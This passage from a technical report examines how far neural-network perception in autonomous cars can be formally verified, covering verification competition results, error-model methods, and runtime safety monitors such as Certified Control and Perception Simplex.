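Comparing the 2025 and 2026 results does not measure progress exactly, because some of the cases changed. VGG16 had one counterexample in 2025 and none in 2026. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks designed for comparisons between years.

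### How far to trust the tools

Another tool, NNV, reported 71 proofs for the 72 object-detection cases in 2025, ten more than α,β-CROWN. But one of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees. NNV also reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 cases, but the organisers counted 19 of them as wrong when they allowed for tiny rounding differences in other tools' counterexamples.

The correct answer is usually unknown, so the organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. SoundnessBench, a 2025 benchmark, tested this weakness with false properties whose counterexamples are hard to find by ordinary search. The tool CORA still reported 18 proofs, and NeuralSAT reported 12. According to the benchmark's description, such reports probably indicate bugs. In the main part of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid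 counterexample, and NeuralSAT gave 94.

AI can now write competitive tools of this kind. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. It came second in the 2026 competition, with no wrong answers recorded in the main part.

A regulator would have more reason to trust a result if the tool also produced a proof that separate, simpler software could check. Ladner and colleagues describe producing such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

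Rounding complicates these proofs as well as audits, because many tools assume exact arithmetic. Kaulen and colleagues found that a counterexample could break a property on one computer but not another. A proof with almost no margin, such as a lowest possible score of 0.75001 against a required 0.75, might therefore not hold on the car's own chip.

### What one solved case covers

A proof about one photograph covers far more images than anyone could test. If each of the photograph's 8,112 colour values can stay the same or move one level up or down, the proof covers about 10³⁸⁷⁰ images, all of which would look the same to a person.

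An ordinary change in the scene produces an image far outside the set. If the camera moves slightly, the edge of the sign may shift by one pixel, turning a red pixel white. The next frame of the same approach is therefore a separate case, and so is the same sign in rain or at night. A car is very unlikely ever to record an image that falls inside one of these sets, though the proofs do provide evidence that small disturbances do not disrupt the network's output. The car could not run a new proof for each frame, because at 30 mph it would travel 4 km in the five minutes that the competition allows for an object-detection case.

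The property may also be narrower than it sounds. In the object-detection benchmark, a case counts as proved if at least one box still identifies the original object with a high enough score. The proof does not rule out additional boxes around objects that don't exist. It applies only to the network's raw output, so it does not cover the later step that removes duplicate boxes.

Some benchmarks describe changes in more realistic terms. MetaRoom covers camera movements in indoor scenes, and α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 cases in 2026. However, the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, which a car at 30 mph covers in less than a microsecond.

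Another approach is to generate the images with a second network. In the cGAN benchmark, a generator draws a vehicle ahead from five numbers, one for its distance and four for the surroundings. The tool checks whether the perception network's distance estimate stays close to the distance used to draw the picture. An engineer can therefore specify a range of distances without describing any pixels. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 cases, proving the property in 8 and finding counterexamples in 12. But the pictures are at most 64 × 64 pixels, and a proof covers only scenes that the generator can draw, which might not include a cyclist in front of the vehicle.

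Engineers can also train a network to make proofs easier, but this can reduce its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues include results for image classifiers trained this way. One classifier that had to withstand changes of two levels out of 255 classified 84% of test images correctly, and the tool could prove for 66% that such changes would not alter the answer. When a network of the same design had to withstand changes of eight levels, those figures fell to 57% and 35%.

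### Verifying only the last layers

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied an Audi network that reads camera images and outputs the next point the car should drive towards. They wanted to prove statements such as "if the road bends sharply right, the network never steers far left". Nobody can express "bends sharply right" as a condition on pixels, and the network was too large to analyse as a whole, so they started the verification at a layer inside the network instead of at the input image.

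The method starts at a layer near the output, where a limited number of values summarise the image. It trains a small additional network to detect from those values whether the road bends right. The verification tool then searches for a combination of values for which the additional network detects a right bend while the main network steers far left. This search involves only the last layers.

The tool also needs limits on the values that can occur. If it allows any number, it will find counterexamples that no real image could produce. Cheng and colleagues therefore recorded the values that neurons took on the training images and used the range of each as its limits, which might be −0.1 and 0.6 for one neuron. These ranges were often still too loose, so in some cases the team also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons. If two neurons both range from 0 to 1 but never differ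 by more than 0.1, the tool can exclude cases where one is 0 and the other is 1.

The proof assumes that driving will never produce values outside the recorded ranges. The car can check this on every frame with a few comparisons and warn that the proof no longer applies if a value falls outside its range. The computationally intensive analysis runs once, before release, and only these comparisons have to run as fast as frames arrive.

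Cheng and colleagues used data from one stretch of the German A9 motorway to prove that the network would not steer far left on a right-hand bend. They could not prove the same for steering straight ahead, which is probably the more likely mistake. They suspected that this proof failed mainly because of the network itself.

The method also did not work for every condition. An additional network trained to recognise traffic in the next lane did little better than random guessing. The main network had probably discarded that information by its later layers because choosing a path did not require it.

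The additional network can also fail to recognise a right-hand bend, in which case the proof does not apply to that image. Cheng and colleagues account for this with a probability γ, the share of all images that show a right-hand bend but get the answer "no". The guarantee then holds with probability 1 − γ. This can sound better than it is, because γ is a share of all images, not just those with a right-hand bend. If 20% of images show such a bend and the network misses 5% of them, γ is only 1%, but the proof fails to apply to one in twenty of the images with a bend.

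The additional network's mistakes may also coincide with the main network's, because both rely on the same earlier layers. Suppose snow hides the road markings on a bend and those layers produce values typical of a straight road. The additional network detects no bend, and the main network steers straight. The monitor raises no warning because every value stays within its recorded range.

A manufacturer that updates its network often would also have to repeat the proof. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, showed how to reuse parts of an old proof. In their example, two inputs range from −1 to 1, and simple range calculations give a maximum of 12 for a neuron in the second layer. The old proof established that any value up to 12 for that neuron leads to a safe output. New driving data then extends the input range to 1.1, and the calculated maximum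 rises to 12.4, which the old proof doesn't cover. But an exact analysis of just the first two layers gives a true maximum of 6.2, so the rest of the old proof still holds.

Another of their methods uses a limit on how fast the output can change. If the output changes by at most 100 times the change in the input, and every new input lies within 0.02 of an old one, the output can move by at most 2. An old output range of 1 to 8 then widens to −1 to 10, which is still within a safe range of −10 to 10.

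Cheng and Yan tested their methods on a one-tenth-scale vehicle that used a camera to follow a lane. In the best case, the new proof took 0.16% as long as the original. If the old proof cannot be adapted, the engineers have to start the proof again.

### Replacing the network with its errors

A proof about a network does not establish that the car stays safe, because a car can recover from some perception errors but not others. Engineers can instead prove a property of the whole vehicle, treating the network as a source of random errors. The size of the network then makes no difference, because they need only its outputs on labelled data.

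In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway using TaxiNet, a perception network from Boeing. They counted how often the network gave each answer for each true position of the aircraft. For example, when the aircraft is slightly left of the centre line, the network might answer "left" 90% of the time, "centre" 7% and "right" 3%. The controller would respond by steering right, straight or left, respectively, so the aircraft would return to the centre with probability 0.90, stay slightly left with probability 0.07 and drift further left with probability 0.03.

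Doing this for every position gives a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. One state represents failure, which here means straying too far from the centre line, and the aircraft cannot leave it. Standard software can then calculate the probability of reaching that state.

The error rates depend heavily on the conditions. TaxiNet estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but 53.87% of dark ones. Pooling equal numbers of both would give 72.56%, which would understate accuracy in bright conditions and overstate it in dark ones. Watson and colleagues therefore build a separate model for each condition and join these models into a sequence of scenarios.

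To join two scenarios, they add the probability of failing in the first to the probability of surviving it and failing in the second. If a bright stretch has a 0.1% chance of failure and the dark stretch after it has a 2% chance, the total is

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.02 = 0.02098, or about 2.1%.

The full method does the same calculation with matrices, because the aircraft's position at the end of one stretch affects its chances in the next. It can also bound the probability of failure when the order of the conditions is not known in advance. Engineers can also work backwards from an acceptable probability of failure to the starting positions that satisfy it. A second case study applies the method to a simulated racing car that uses lidar, with separate scenarios for straights, left turns and right turns. Failure means hitting the edge of the track or taking too long to complete a section.

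### Allowing for uncertainty in the error rates

Measured error rates are only estimates. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, point out that an overly optimistic error model can make an unsafe system appear safe. They tested an automatic emergency braking system with the YOLO11 detector in the CARLA driving simulator.

Part of the uncertainty comes from limited data. Suppose a detector misses an obstacle in 5 of 100 test images. Its measured miss rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 11.3%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. If misses are independent, the chance of missing the obstacle three times in a row is about 1 in 8,000 at the measured rate and about 1 in 700 at the higher one.

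Dividing a continuous road into a limited number of states also adds uncertainty. For example, a model might use one miss rate for all distances between 20 m and 30 m. If the detector misses 1% of obstacles at 20 m and 10% at 30 m, an average of about 5% is too low for the far end of the range.

Cleaveland and colleagues replace each single probability with an interval wide enough to allow for both limited data and changes in detection within each range of distances. They use confidence intervals for the first and fit a logistic regression curve to estimate the second. The verification software then uses the worst value in every interval to calculate a lower limit on the probability that the car stays safe. They prove that, with high probability, their model does not overstate safety. In their experiments it did not, while simpler models did.

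### When the error model does not match the road

If the error model is wrong, the calculation is still correct, but its conclusion does not apply to the real car. The most dangerous mismatch may come from errors that persist from one frame to the next. Watson and colleagues' model draws each perception result at random, given the current state and conditions. With a miss rate of 5%, the chance of ten misses in a row would be about 1 in 10 trillion. But if the detector misses one sign in twenty in every frame because a branch hides it, and always finds the others, the chance of ten misses in a row is 5%.

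The test by Vassilev and colleagues with a partly hidden stop sign showed that real detectors behave like this. Engineers could add hidden signs as a separate scenario or give the model a memory of recent errors, but they would first have to know the problem existed.

Conditions missing from the data cause a similar failure. At the same score threshold, the detector that Taylor and colleagues tested missed more objects at night than on clear days, so an error model fitted to clear days would underestimate misses at night. The confidence intervals of Cleaveland and colleagues would not solve this, because they account only for having too few images from the right conditions. Cleaveland and colleagues also ran their tests with YOLO11 in a simulator, so applying the result to a real road requires evidence that the detector makes similar errors there.

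A software update creates the same problem, since the new network may make different errors. The manufacturer would have to measure those errors and repeat the analysis. It could also audit real drives and withdraw the guarantee if the error rates it finds differ too much from those in the model.

### Proving a guarantee about a secret network

A verification tool needs the network's weights, which a manufacturer may refuse to give to a regulator. With a zero-knowledge proof, the manufacturer could commit to the weights, run the verification itself and then prove that the committed network has the required property without revealing the weights. A system published in August 2026 can produce such proofs, but it took about 45 seconds for one very small network.

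The circuit for such a proof must check more than the circuit for a full-inference proof, because it covers a whole set of inputs instead of one. If the original proof needed splits, the circuit would also have to cover every branch. A proof with 1,000 branches could take up to 1,000 times as long as a proof with one, although some of the work might be shared.

Proving time matters less before release than on the road, since the manufacturer needs only one proof for each version of the network. A proof that took a week could still be practical if updates came out every few months. As with accuracy tests, the regulator should choose the images only after the manufacturer has committed to the weights. The car would still need proof of execution or a later audit.

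## Checking outputs against independent evidence while driving

Unlike a formal proof, which engineers finish before release, a runtime check can warn a moving car that its detector has just missed a van. To do so, the check needs evidence about the road that does not come from the detector. Raw lidar readings are one source, because laser beams bounce off a van broken down in the car's lane whether or not a neural network recognises it.

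### A complex system proposes and a simple one checks

Many control systems pair a complex controller that engineers cannot fully verify with a simple one that they can. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, the complex controller normally runs the machine. A monitor tracks the machine's state and switches to the simple controller before it is too late for that controller to keep the machine safe. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond et al., 2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777. Its main flight controller is highly optimised, and a second one, using the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of the simpler design.

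In a car, the simple controller might only brake. At 30 mph, the monitor would switch to it when the distance to an obstacle fell to the stopping distance of 25.6 m.

The simple, safe controller also needs protection from faults in the rest of the software. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, run both controllers on one chip under a hypervisor, a small program that divides the chip's processors and memory between isolated systems. The neural networks run in one system, and the monitor and safe controller run in the other. The hypervisor reserves memory bandwidth for each system, which limits the slowdowns from running a check on the same chip as perception. If a network's output is late, the monitor can switch to the safe controller. The researchers tested the design on a pendulum and a small rover.

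None of this helps if the monitor gets its information about the road from the network. The safety controllers in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) receive the estimated positions and relative speeds of obstacles, but no raw lidar data. If the perception software misses the van, such a controller has no distance to compare with 25.6 m, so the car keeps driving.

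Jackson and colleagues describe perception in such designs as part of the "trusted base", the components that must work correctly for the car to be safe. They consider perception more complicated and error-prone than control, yet these designs leave it unchecked.

### Why a simple detector may not be enough

One solution is to give the monitor its own, simpler perception software. Jackson and colleagues considered this and rejected it because they believe no such monitor can be simple enough to verify while also avoiding unnecessary braking and preventing collisions in a wide range of ordinary conditions. For example, a monitor that never lets the car move is easy to verify and prevents collisions, but it makes the car useless.

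Snow makes these checks difficult because lidar beams bounce off snowflakes. A simple monitor could brake whenever more than 10% of the readings in the lane are closer than the stopping distance, but it would miss a motorcycle that blocks fewer than 10% of the beams. A lower threshold would catch the motorcycle but could make the car brake for snow. Software that distinguishes snowflakes from motorcycles could avoid both mistakes, but it would be much harder to verify.

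### How Certified Control works

Certified Control gives the hard part of the work to the main system, which has to find evidence that its proposed action is safe. The monitor only checks that evidence. In the lidar version, each decision takes five steps:

1. The lidar unit signs its readings, so that other software cannot alter or invent them.
2. The main system discards readings that it attributes to snow. It puts a selection of the others into a certificate, along with the proposed action, such as continuing in the lane.
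3. The monitor checks that every reading in the certificate is at least the stopping distance away.
4. The monitor checks that the readings extend across the whole width and height of the lane, with no gap above a set limit.
5. If the certificate passes, the monitor sends the action to the car's controls. Otherwise it blocks the action or substitutes a safer one, such as braking.

A distant reading is physical evidence that the beam travelled that far without hitting anything. If the gap limit is 20 cm in both directions, any object wider and taller than that must block at least one of the beams in the certificate.

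The main system therefore cannot hide the van, even if its software is faulty or malicious. If it includes the readings from the van, they fail the distance check, and if it leaves them out, the certificate has a gap about 2 m wide. Snowflakes leave much smaller gaps, so the car can usually keep driving in snow.

The gap limit applies at the stopping distance. Because the beams spread as they travel, a 20 cm gap at 25.6 m is only 10 cm wide at half that distance, so the check is stricter for closer objects.

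### Tests of the lidar certificate

Jackson and colleagues tested the design on a one-tenth-scale car, using falling confetti to simulate snow. The monitor accepted certificates when the way ahead was clear. They then placed plastic cables to represent fallen branches and altered the main software so that it wrongly discarded readings from thin obstacles. The missing readings left gaps, and the monitor rejected the certificate.

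The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that produced the certificates. The researchers proved by hand that the monitor's code meets its specification. They also proved the argument about gaps and confirmed it with an automatic theorem prover for up to 100 points. These were small tests, but they show that engineers can fully verify a useful check, which they cannot yet do for a large detector.

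The lidar tests did not include signed readings, which would add delay. In separate timings, signing and checking 100 points took 1.4 ms with a secret key shared by the lidar and the monitor, and 18.1 ms with the fastest public-key method. Covering a 3.7 m wide lane to a height of 2 m, with a point every 15 cm, takes about 400 points. At the same rates, signing and checking them would take about 6 ms with the shared key or 72 ms with the public-key method. Both times fit within the 134 ms left over in the rough time budget for a stop sign.

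### Checking lane lines

The same approach can check where the lane is, although the evidence is weaker. The main system submits a signed camera image and two curves, which are its estimate of the lane lines. The monitor checks that the curves are parallel and the right distance apart, which is 12 feet (3.7 m) on a US motorway. It then uses conventional image processing to check that the image contains bright lines or edges where the curves should appear.

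Jackson and colleagues ran this monitor on recorded drives from cars using openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. It caught several cases where openpilot's network had misplaced the lane lines. Each check took about 180 ms on a laptop, which is too slow for the time budget, but the researchers expect they could make it faster.

The check also rejected correct lane lines when queues of cars at traffic lights hid the markings and, in one case, when a line was too faded. If the car stopped for every rejection, it would stop on any road with worn paint. Jackson and colleagues reply that a designer who is willing to rely on faint lines can relax the check, and that the certificate then makes the lower level of confidence explicit. This is a fair answer, but the designer must still choose between unnecessary stops and weaker evidence.

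False lines can also look convincing. In one online video, a car using Tesla's Autopilot nearly hit a concrete barrier, apparently because its software mistook a band of sunlight on the barrier for a lane line. The monitor rejected the lines in that image because of their geometry, but another reflection might pass. The researchers therefore built a version that also requires lidar readings to show that the line lies on the ground. When tape on a raised platform looked like a lane line in the camera image, this version correctly rejected it. However, the monitor relied on the main system's calculation of where the ground was, without checking it.

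### Perception Simplex and detectability

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the monitor its own detector but makes the detector's task much easier. The detector does not classify objects, because a car has to avoid a van and a wall alike. It is allowed to report an object as closer than it is, since this causes early braking but not a collision, but it must not report an object as much further away than it is. It can also ignore anything completely hidden behind another obstacle.

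The detector, an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering, looks for places where the road seems to become steep. Working upwards from the lowest lidar beam, it calculates the slope between each hit and the next. On a flat road the slope is close to zero. If the next hit is 1 m further away and 0.5 m higher, the slope is about 27°. A change of more than 10° marks the start of an obstacle.

Detection is certain if two neighbouring beams hit a vertical surface and a lower beam hits the road in front of it. The slope is 0° on the road and 90° between the two hits on the surface. It changes from one to the other in at most two steps, so at least one step must be 45° or more, far above the 10° threshold.

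Beams spread out with distance, so a distant object has to be taller for two of them to hit it. Bansal and colleagues summarise this in a detectability model, which states the conditions under which the algorithm always finds an object. In its simplest form, the height *y* and the distance *x* must satisfy

*y* ≥ *ax* + *b*,

where *a* and *b* depend on the lidar and where it sits on the car. For the 64-beam lidar in the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of driving data, the minimum height stayed below 0.5 m throughout the sensor's 75 m range.

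This gives a safe speed. If the detector always finds a certain kind of obstacle by the time it is *D* metres away, the car must be able to stop within *D*. With a braking rate *α* and a delay *L* before braking, the maximum speed is

*v* = √((*αL*)² + 2*αD*) − *αL*.

Bansal and colleagues simulated a 32-beam lidar, an obstacle 0.75 m high and braking at 7.5 m/s². With a 10 ms delay, the limit was 17.71 m/s (about 40 mph), which implies that *D* was about 21 m.

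A delay of 10 ms is too optimistic for a real car. In the paper's measurements, the detector and the software that compares its results with the network's together took up to 48 ms. That delay would lower the limit slightly, to 17.4 m/s. With the one-second reaction time from the stop-sign example, the limit would fall to 11.8 m/s (26 mph). With the same reaction time, the 64-beam lidar would raise it to about 60 mph, because it detects such an obstacle from 75 m.

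### Faults caught in the tests

While the car drives, Perception Simplex compares the obstacles found by the simple detector with the main system's list. If an obstacle is missing from the list and the car could hit it before stopping, the car brakes.

Bansal and colleagues first tested the simple detector on 16 randomly chosen clear-weather scenes from the Waymo data. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled instances of obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison classed 7,402 of them as detected and the other 163 as possible misses. The researchers inspected the 163 by hand and concluded that none was a real miss. In 153 cases the label was too large or in the wrong place, and in ten the detector had split one vehicle into two boxes.

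This is strong evidence for ordinary traffic in clear weather. But the researchers judged the doubtful cases themselves, and many instances were the same objects in successive frames. The labels mainly covered vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, so the result provides little evidence about debris such as a fallen tyre.

They then ran 2,400 simulations with Apollo as the main system. In a third of them, they deleted a stationary vehicle from Apollo's list of objects. When the car started below 17.71 m/s, these runs had the same outcomes as runs in which the car braked fully from the start. Above that speed, there were more collisions when the vehicle was deleted than when the car braked immediately.

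### What the simple detector cannot see

The guarantee applies only to objects and conditions that fit the detectability model.

| Object or condition | Limitation |
|---|---|
| Low objects | Too few beams may hit them |
| Narrow objects | At 75 m, anything less than about 17 cm wide can fall between readings |
| Objects less than 6.7 m away | The main lidar has no reading from the road in front of them, so the car needs extra sensors |
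| Surfaces with a slope below 10° | They look like road |
| Very reflective, dark or transparent surfaces | The beam may not return |
| Haze and dense fog | Range falls to roughly a tenth in haze and a hundredth in dense fog |
| Objects moving towards or across the car's path | The guarantee covers only objects that are stationary or moving away |

In dense fog, a range of 75 m would shrink to 75 cm, so the car would practically have to stop. The proof also covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. Later steps remove noise and draw boundaries around objects, and a fault in those could still hide an obstacle.

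Perception Simplex would probably not have prevented the Tempe crash, although Bansal and colleagues cite the crash as one of the accidents that motivated their work. Uber's software had detected Elaine Herzberg but predicted her path wrongly. Perception Simplex does not intervene when the main system has already detected an object, even if the car is about to hit it. The researchers defend this rule with the example of a deer. Hitting it may be safer than swerving or braking into other traffic, and the simple layer cannot judge which is better. Also, Herzberg was crossing the road, and the car was travelling at 44 mph, above the simulated limit.

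Certified Control's monitor does not rely on what the main system has detected, so it would have rejected any certificate for continuing once the pedestrian blocked the lane within the stopping distance. The car might have been too close to stop by then, but it could have braked without Uber's one-second delay.

### The same missed van

The broken-down van shows how these checks differ from the proof in Hermes' Seal. The table compares three mistakes by the main system's network.

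| Check | Misses the van | Invents a van | Misses a stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about the outputs | No message, so no proof to check | A valid proof is possible | No message, so no proof to check |
| Certified Control with lidar | Car brakes | No correction | No correction |
| Perception Simplex | Car brakes | No correction | No correction |

The two runtime checks catch the missed van because they start from the lidar readings instead of the network's list. They do not correct an invented van, because they only prevent the car from continuing when it should brake. They also do not detect the missed stop sign, because a sign beside the road does not block the lane and its meaning cannot be determined from lidar geometry.

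Hasan and colleagues' checks are meant for use by other vehicles, while these monitors protect the car that carries them. A following car could run Perception Simplex itself, but its lidar could not detect an obstacle behind a building, which is the kind of obstacle broadcasts are meant to reveal. The leading car could send its lidar certificate, but a receiver could check it only if the lidar used public-key signatures.

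### Braking without need

A monitor that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If one decision in 10,000 is a false alarm, the car brakes unnecessarily three or four times an hour. The designer could require three alarms in a row before braking, but this would delay real emergency braking by 200 ms, during which a car at 30 mph travels 2.7 m. Uber's one-second delay was also meant to prevent unnecessary braking.

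Certified Control can cause false alarms in several ways. A bug may stop the main system from producing a good certificate on a clear road. A paper bag can block as many beams as a rock, so the monitor cannot tell them apart.

Open roads may also be a problem. Suppose the lidar is 2.18 m above a flat road and has a range of 75 m, as in the Waymo data. A beam more than about 1.4 m above the road 25.6 m away would not reach the ground within range, so it would return nothing. The certificate then has no evidence for the upper part of the lane. The designer could exclude that part, but the monitor might then miss the side of a high trailer with open space underneath.

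Perception Simplex can brake unnecessarily for objects beside the car's lane. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) placed a stationary obstacle in a neighbouring lane and made the main system ignore it. The car could have passed safely, but with Perception Simplex it completed only one of ten runs and made an emergency stop in the other nine. This supports Jackson and colleagues' prediction that a monitor with simple perception would brake too often.

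Synergistic Simplex reduces the problem by letting the simple layer use the main system's lane detection. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane and ignores the rest. Synergistic Simplex completed seven of ten runs in the same test. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car hit it every time with the main system alone, but always stopped with either Perception Simplex or Synergistic Simplex.

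Using the network's output in this way could undermine the check, so Bansal and colleagues do not let the simple layer use anything that the main obstacle detector also depends on. Otherwise, one fault could disable both. They argue that lane detection is independent of obstacle detection and that the car has to detect the lane correctly anyway.

The independence is doubtful in their test because a single end-to-end driving model, TransFuser++, produced both the lanes and the detections. If that model missed the van and also misplaced the lane boundary, the simple layer might assign the van to the next lane and only release the accelerator.

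The added risk could be large. Suppose both functions fail, the lane error alone has a 20% chance of causing a crash, and the missed van would cause one 90% of the time without a check. Suppose also that the lane error misleads the simple layer half the time. The formulas in *Synergistic Simplex* then give a 92% chance of a crash with no check, 20% with Perception Simplex and 56% with the new version. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge the extra risk but say neither design's guarantee covers such double failures.

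In a safer change, the simple layer sends the missed obstacle's location to the main planner, which proposes a new path. The simple layer then checks that path and brakes if it is still unsafe. In a separate simulation, the car completed 29 of 39 runs with this change, because it sometimes changed lanes early enough to avoid an emergency stop. The researchers have not yet tested both changes in one driving system.

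### Independent checks in commercial cars

Companies describe similar designs, but in their own accounts and with few details. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, NVIDIA's Kani describes the software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA as an end-to-end driving system with a "parallel classical safety stack". The stack is meant to provide redundancy in sensing, planning and execution, so it appears to cover more than the controller. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* says the company pairs its Alpamayo driving model with "independent safety checks".

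Neither description explains how the second stack detects obstacles or how often it misses one or brakes unnecessarily. If it uses another neural network, it might still catch many faults, but engineers could not verify it as they can a 32-line monitor. The CLA received the highest overall safety score of 2025 from Euro NCAP, Europe's independent car-safety programme. Euro NCAP's tests include automatic emergency braking, but they assess the whole car and do not show whether the two stacks would fail together.

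According to Waymo, its onboard layer can reject a turn that is too sharp or a path through a red light. The layer could reject a path through the missed van only if it also had evidence that the van is there.
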